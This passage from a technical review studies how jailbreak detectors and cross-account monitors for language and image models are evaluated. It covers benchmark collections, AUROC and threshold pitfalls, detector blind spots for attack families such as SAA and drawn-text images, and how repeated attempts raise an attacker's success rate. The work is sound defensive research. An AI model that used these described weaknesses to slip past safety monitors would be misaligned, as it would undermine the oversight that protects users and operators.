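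1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. The process continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request.
3. The monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. It counts the types of harm in the ten answers and flags the prompt if there are at least five.

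Counting types of harm rather than harmful answers avoids the common error of mistaking a prompt that produces one type of harm for a reusable jailbreak. If a user's long violent story draws out a violent answer, the test model may continue the story whatever request is substituted, giving ten violent answers but only one type of harm. A reusable jailbreak would produce answers that match each request, whether about fraud, weapons, self-harm or something else.

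Active monitoring flagged 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better on this dataset, but active monitoring did better on two automated attacks that the dataset does not contain. Of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% for one attack and 79% for the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector.

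The method needs a finished answer and then at least ten more, so it works better for discovering new jailbreaks than for blocking requests. Analysts could add the jailbreaks it finds to the detector's training data.

### Stored conversations and privacy

Monitoring across accounts requires a service to keep and search what people have written. Brown and colleagues' monitor needs the stored conversations as well as their embeddings, because its second model reads them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes another such monitor, lists consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems to solve before deployment.

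Limiting storage can reduce the privacy exposure. TwinGate's store can merge similar requests into one entry. In tests with parts of an attack spaced far apart, it worked almost as well when it could hold only a quarter of the traffic, but clearly worse at 15%. Deleting old records to protect privacy, however, makes slow attacks harder to catch.

Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, shows the same conflict. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system revealed coordinated misuse, such as automated spam from several accounts. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, the system removes personal details, discards small clusters and has a language model check each summary for leaks. The cut-off might be 50 conversations per cluster. Discarding smaller clusters protects individuals, but it would also remove the four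 pharmacy questions.

### The cost of blocking a cluster

In the version of the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested, once the second model judges a cluster harmful, the service refuses every later query that joins it, including legitimate ones. If this happened to the pharmacy cluster, a pharmacist with a broken lock might get no help because of what other people had asked. An attacker could also trigger such blocks deliberately to make the monitor too disruptive to keep.

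In Brown and colleagues' procedure, the second model decides on each new request, which should reduce the harm. But the model's input still includes other people's suspicious questions alongside the pharmacist's. If TwinGate wrongly blocks a harmless request, it will reuse that verdict for the next person who sends nearly the same words. Sun, Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make TwinGate refuse more harmless requests, and the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

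### What a version for images would need

Nobody appears to have published a full test of such a monitor on image jailbreaks. The closest work is Azarafrooz's benchmark, in which four of the 26 attack scenarios include images. That is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the images contain hidden instructions meant to mislead an agent rather than a user's own jailbreak attempts.

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model of the same name that processes all the images, questions and answers in a conversation together. It does this because an attacker may show an object in one turn and refer to it only indirectly in a later one. The model outperformed existing guards in the researchers' tests, but it covers only one conversation at a time.

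A developer would have to change nearly every step of Brown and colleagues' monitor to extend it to images. The ordinary monitor would need to read the image and text together, or it would give a low score to a harmful request drawn in a picture. The embedding would have to represent what the user wants rather than how the picture looks, so that a typed request, a diagram and a photograph with the same goal fall in the same cluster. TwinGate's training method might help if the training data included each harmful goal in all of these forms.

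Exact duplicate checks would also fail, since saving a picture again can change its data without changing what it shows. The second model would have to process many pictures at once. In Qwen3-VL, an image 896 pixels square takes 784 tokens, so ten would take 7,840. Written descriptions would use fewer tokens but might omit the detail that makes a request harmful.

Magnet would probably need the fewest changes to handle images because it examines only the model's answers. If the model answers in text, its answer to a request drawn in an image has the same components as its answer to a typed one. Active monitoring would suit some image jailbreaks better than others. If the image contains optimised noise, the monitor could keep the image and replace the typed request. If the request is drawn in the image, the monitor would have to redraw the words. If the image is a photograph of spoiled food,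 there may be no reusable part to test.

Stored photographs would add to the privacy problem because they can show faces, homes and documents that a text filter for personal details would miss. A convincing test of this monitoring would need both attackers who pursue one goal through several kinds of image from different accounts and honest users who send similar images for harmless reasons.

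## How jailbreak detectors are tested, and what the scores mean

Detectors that judge one input at a time have an established kind of test. Researchers usually take attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep or JailBreakV-28K and harmless image–text pairs from MM-Vet, then calculate how well the detector ranks the attacks above the harmless pairs. JailDAM, SelfGuard and MTK all report this measure, called AUROC. There is no established test yet for monitoring image jailbreaks across accounts.

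### What the collections contain

| Collection | Size | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 pairs | A question from one of 13 scenarios, with a generated picture, a drawn phrase or both |
| FigStep | 500 requests | A harmful request drawn as text, with a neutral typed prompt |
| JailBreakV-28K | 28,000 pairs | Drawn text, a generated picture or a mixture, with many attack strategies |
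| MM-Vet | 218 questions | An everyday question about a picture |

For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions and pick out the key phrase in each. They made three images per question: a picture generated from the phrase, the phrase in black on white, and the picture with the phrase underneath. They then used standard templates to reword the typed question to refer to the image instead of containing the phrase.

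In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) turned 50 requests on each of ten forbidden topics into images and sent every image with the same typed prompt. JailBreakV-28K is far larger and covers a wider range of attacks, according to the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026).

Tests built from much the same collections can give the same detector very different scores. JailDAM's developers reported AUROCs of 0.947 to 0.961. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, JailDAM reached only 0.598 to 0.671 when the target model was LLaVA-1.6, and 0.519 to 0.634 when it was Qwen-VL. JailDAM does not use the target model, so the choice of model should not affect its score. The tests presumably differed in the inputs they sampled or in how the researchers trained the detector.

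### Scoring well by noticing drawn text

Two thirds of the images in MM-SafetyBench and all of those in FigStep contain drawn text, but most MM-Vet images do not. A detector could therefore do well on these tests by detecting the text, without being able to recognise harm.

Take a detector that flags every picture containing a drawn phrase and passes everything else. It gives only two possible scores, so many comparisons between an attack and a benign input are ties, which count one half. Its AUROC is then

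$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

Suppose a detector flags every picture that contains text, and 20% of the benign pictures do. On FigStep, it would flag every attack and have an AUROC of (1 + 1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.90, higher than five of the six detectors that Jing and colleagues compared with SelfGuard on that benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, its AUROC would be about 0.73. In use, it would also flag every harmless receipt, road sign and screenshot.

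FigStep has an even easier cue, because all its attacks use the same typed prompt. A detector that recognised this prompt would score a perfect 1.0, but an attacker could defeat it by rewording a sentence. SelfGuard's drawn-text control addressed the first shortcut, the lettering. Ruling out both shortcuts requires harmless inputs with the same lettering and typed prompt as the attacks.

Few benchmarks make it easy to vary the wording and the meaning of a request independently. *MMJailBench* (2026) notes that earlier collections were not designed to do this. It separates the harmful intent, the framing of the prompt, the content of the picture, and whether the image or the text carries the instruction. A detector that responds to intent should change its score when only the intent changes.

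Some of the questions that MM-SafetyBench counts as attacks are not very harmful. About a quarter ask for legal, financial or health advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key phrases in these questions are typically harmless, but include the questions because a model may lack the expertise to answer safely. With no image, LLaVA-1.5's answers to 79% to 92% of these questions counted as successful attacks, compared with 3% to 26% for scenarios such as fraud and hate speech. A detector gets a lower score on this benchmark if it allows a question about a pension plan, although few operators would want to block it.

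### When attacks are rare

The usual tests contain roughly as many attacks as harmless inputs, or more. Real traffic is very different. Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless queries | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are real attacks. If a person needed one minute to check each alarm, finding those 90 attacks would take 168 hours. If the service blocked flagged queries automatically, it would turn away 111 honest users for every attack it stopped.

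The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of queries that are attacks,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

With equal numbers of attacks and harmless queries, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common attacks are, so an operator could not detect this problem from AUROC.

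For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless queries. MM-Vet is too small to show whether a detector achieves this. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any of its 218 questions, the true FPR could be as high as 1.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 14,000 false alarms per million harmless queries. The 1.4% limit also assumes that real users' questions resemble those in MM-Vet, which they may not.

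### Thresholds that do not carry over to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how far this last assumption fails for text-only models. They ran four detectors that use a model's internal states or gradients: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states). They tested these on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, using attacks from twelve families. For comparison, they added a perplexity filter, which flags text containing improbable sequences of words.

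Each detector's threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The rate was then measured on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%, and GradSafe flagged 7.8% to 30.4%. HiddenDetect stayed closest to the intended rate, at 2.6% to 9.8%.

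With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, where the FPR was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

The main reason seems to be that the detectors score Dolly prompts as safer than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic. For MTK and the linear probe, another reason for the low scores is that some of their benign examples also came from Dolly. More calibration prompts would not solve this. Calibrating MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly.

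Recalibrating the detectors' thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms down to roughly the intended rate, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. GradSafe's average detection rate on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%, and the linear probe's on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the detection in the first test had depended on thresholds that would have flagged too many harmless prompts from real users.

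### An AUROC of 0.918 and a TPR of 0.002

The averages also hid attack families that a detector missed almost completely. After recalibration, MTK's AUROC on Llama-3 was 0.918 for SAA, a family that attaches extra text to a harmful request, but its TPR at the 5% threshold was 0.002, meaning it caught one attack in 500.

These figures are compatible because AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds. If a detector scores every attack higher than 918 of 1,000 benign prompts but lower than the other 82, its AUROC is 0.918. To keep the FPR at 5%, the operator has to set the threshold so that only 50 benign prompts exceed it. That threshold is above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of the attacks.

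On Llama-2, MTK flagged 11.4% of SAA attacks at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores fall in such a narrow band that a small change in the threshold greatly changes the detection rate. An operator who needed an FPR of 1% would catch at most 11.4% of these attacks.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the failure might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 versions with different requests. MTK still flagged only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral. On the two Llama models, it caught more than 93% of the same requests without the added text.

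Other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% threshold. This was still true of nine combinations when SAA was left out.

The results were worse when the researchers aimed for an FPR of 1%. This table gives averages over the twelve families, with the range across the four models:

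| Detector | AUROC | TPR, 5% target | TPR, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. AUROC was also a poor predictor of which detector would catch more attacks at this threshold. On Llama-2, MTK had a higher AUROC than the perplexity filter (0.935 compared with 0.574), but the filter caught more attacks (17.1% compared with 12.5%). The filter caught every SAA attack but few of the others. The two methods might therefore work better together if their combined false alarms stayed within the limit.

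The table does not compare the internal detectors fairly, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models. It also provides no direct evidence about images. But Liang and colleagues' LoD had the same problem on multimodal models. Despite a high AUROC, it caught no MML attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Changing the reference prompts

Some detectors' results also depend on the examples they compare an input with. MTK uses 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new references from the same sources and left everything else unchanged, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The references depend on the random seed, which also affects other parts of MTK. Among about 50 seeds, those in MTK's released settings gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest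 on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about why the released seeds ranked so high, but results from one seed are clearly not enough to judge a detector.

Random draws can't show which change in the references matters, so the researchers made specific ones. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They recalibrated the threshold to a 5% FPR each time and averaged over three sets of references:

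| Model | References | SAA flagged | Other 11 families flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Original | 4.0% | 61.0% |
| | Control | 0.0% | 55.5% |
| | SAA-style | 70.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | Original | 0.2% | 78.5% |
| | Control | 0.2% | 78.9% |
| | SAA-style | 100% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | Original | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| | Control | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| | SAA-style | 32.4% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | Original | 1.1% | 56.3% |
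| | Control | 0.9% | 55.9% |
| | SAA-style | 100% | 49.2% |

The SAA-style references closed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families as much as the SAA-style references did, so there is no clear sign of a trade-off there. On Mistral, the SAA-style references made every result worse.

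MTK flags prompts whose neighbours differ from those of a typical benign prompt, which helps explain these uneven results. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references among their neighbours than benign prompts did, so little in their neighbourhoods would lead MTK to flag them. Adding harmful references similar to the SAA prompts changed this, but it also changed the neighbourhoods of all other prompts, including the benign ones that set the threshold.

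An operator who patches a detector against one new attack therefore needs to retest it on all the old ones. Patching also removes one of MTK's advantages, needing no examples of jailbreaks.

### Alarming but harmless inputs

The MTK paper calls a request pseudo-malicious if it contains alarming words but has a harmless purpose, such as a shop owner asking how shoplifters usually operate. In tests on text-only models, the paper set detection thresholds for an FPR of about 5% on ordinary prompts, then measured the FPR on pseudo-malicious ones. It rose from 4% to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to screen requests, and from 5% to 32% for HSF, a small classifier that reads hidden states.

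Adding alarming but harmless prompts to the detectors' training data usually reduced these false alarms, but the detectors often caught fewer jailbreaks too. For SaP, another detector based on hidden states, the FPR on alarming prompts fell from 3% to 1%, and the TPR fell from 73% to 41%.

The multimodal version of the test used harmless image–text pairs from USB, a safety benchmark, and attacks from MM-SafetyBench:

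| Detector | FPR, LLaVA-1.6 | FPR, Qwen-VL | Precision, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 44.5% | 23.6% | 58.6% |
| JailDAM | 27.1% | 21.4% | 62.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 23.4% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| MirrorCheck | 21.0% | 18.3% | 76.9% |
| ECSO | 14.7% | 24.7% | 71.4% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| MTK | 1.4% | 7.3% | 95.4% |

JailGuard did worst on LLaVA-1.6, flagging 44.5% of the harmless inputs. It flags an input when the model's answers to altered copies of it disagree. A model that is unsure whether to refuse an alarming question may well answer some copies and refuse others.

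MTK had by far the fewest false alarms, but it had an advantage because fifty of its benign references came from USB, the same source as the harmless test inputs. It may also have missed many attacks. The paper describes its evaluations as using equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. If this one did too, a precision of 95.4% at an FPR of 1.4% implies a TPR of only about 29%. The same calculation gives about 63% for JailGuard and 2% for CIDER, whose fairly low FPR would then mean only that it flagged very few inputs of either kind.

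This test did not include SelfGuard, and SelfGuard's own test used different atypical harmless inputs, so the false-alarm rates are not comparable.

### Who decides that an attack has succeeded

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack prompts that a detector flags. An operator also wants to know how many harmful answers get through, but that count usually depends on language models to classify the answers, and they make mistakes.

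Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these mistakes distort the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate. Let $\text{TPR}_J$ be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge calls harmful, and $\text{FPR}_J$ the share of harmless answers that it also calls harmful. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}_J \, \alpha + \text{FPR}_J \, (1-\alpha).$$

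Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's $\text{TPR}_J$ and $\text{FPR}_J$ are 76% and 16% on the first model's answers, the measured success rate is 46%. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second model's answers, the measured success rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers, and the judge's accuracy alone would not show this difference.

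*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of text-only models' answers. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often close to random guessing. In an example comparison, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps the one most likely to be harmful looked the strongest, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

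These were hard cases, because people labelled only answers that a fifth automated judge had already marked as harmful. Plain refusals are much easier to recognise, so judges are probably more accurate on ordinary test results than the study's title suggests. The finding still matters for attack success rates, which count the answers that a judge marks as harmful.

A judge's verdicts also depend on which prompt it is given with each answer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the same judge twice on a saved set of answers from a text-only model. Across four versions of the attack, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when given the attacker's full prompt, but only 3% to 18% when given the original harmful request instead.

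A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge that scores it. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence runs the judge on every answer and blocks whatever it labels unsafe. This defence would get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge missed. Guard models and judges are often trained on similar data, so a milder form of this problem could be common.

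A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. In Hong and colleagues' tests without any defence, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests but to only 25% of disguised ones, on average. The models in the study sometimes failed to understand a disguised request. A stronger model might understand it, so a detector that appears to work with a weak model may fail with a stronger one.

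### One attempt or many

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison scored one text jailbreak on the best of 392 answers and another on a single answer. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively, and the difference may be due more to the number of attempts than to the methods.

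In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attempts and half of the rest produce a harmful answer, so each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because many detectors give identical inputs identical scores, so the attacker has to vary the image or the wording.

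Those 20 attempts would also trigger about 18 alarms. A service that suspends accounts after a few alarms would probably stop this attacker early, while one that only rejects flagged inputs would not. The protection an operator can expect therefore depends on how the service responds to alarms as well as on the detector's TPR.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker may send

Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks that were not designed to evade these detectors, as is the case in most multimodal tests. The resulting detection rates are best read as optimistic, because an attacker who knows the detector can do at least as well by choosing the published attack it detects least often.

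*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) explains why security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. A defence that relies on a secret design fails completely once that design is known. Attackers with full knowledge can also mount the strongest attacks, which give the most accurate measure of robustness.

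A fully informed attack can still be weak. Researchers testing image classifiers could detect this by removing the limit on pixel changes. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always be able to fool the classifier, so if the defence still seemed to hold, the test was flawed. This check doesn't work for language models. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated attacks on these models often failed even with no limit, while people still found jailbreaks that the automated attacks missed. The check may still be useful for testing multimodal models against optimised noise, because the attacker can calculate how to change the pixels.

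Limits on pixel changes also made defences comparable. If two teams report robust accuracy at 8/255, both figures refer to the same set of permitted images. Anyone who invents a stronger attack can run it on both defences and correct the figures. Jailbreaks have no such limit, which Rando and colleagues give as a reason defences are hard to compare. Each team picks a list of attacks, and its result applies to that list. As a result, MMJ-Bench ended up with strong results for CIDER and AdaShield that nobody can compare.

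*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) puts multimodal attacks, defences and scoring on one platform, which makes results comparable for the attacks it includes. A detector that does well on all of them may still fail on a new attack. Developers also often change commercial models without notice, so a team that repeats a test six months later may be testing a different system.

Researchers can still set other kinds of limits. Schwinn and colleagues suggest counting the attacker's computing effort as part of the threat, and testing one type of harm at a time instead of mixing copyright with toxicity. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating before any test what counts as success, which harmful goals the test samples from, and what the attacker knows and can use. For images, a team could specify an attacker who gets 100 attempts per goal, has full knowledge of the detector, and uses only unedited photographs.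 These limits would exclude most possible attacks, but another team could repeat the test and compare the results.

### The minimum to report

None of the multimodal tests described so far reports all of the following, which an operator would need in order to judge a detector:

- The type of model (image classifier, text-only or multimodal), its exact version, and what the attacker may send, knows about the detector and can spend in attempts and computing.
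- The TPR for each family of attack at a stated FPR of 1% or lower. AUROC can accompany these figures but not replace them.
- The FPR on harmless inputs that resemble the service's real traffic and played no part in setting the threshold, along with their number. At an FPR of 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 harmless inputs to see even ten false alarms.
- Separate FPRs for alarming but harmless requests and for harmless text drawn in images, with the same lettering and typed prompts as the attacks. For harmful combinations, the test should also pair each photograph with a harmless question and each question with a harmless photograph.
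- Results for several random draws of the training or reference examples, including the worst.
- At least one attack designed for the detector, with enough detail about the effort behind it for others to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.
- Attack success with and without the detector, both per attempt and after a stated number of attempts. The report should name the judge, specify what text it read and give its error rates against human labels for each model and attack.
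- The cost to ordinary users in time and lost answers. In Hong and colleagues' tests on six commercial text models, JailGuard lowered attack success from 26.6% to 16.5%, but refusals of harmless open-ended requests rose by 26 percentage points.
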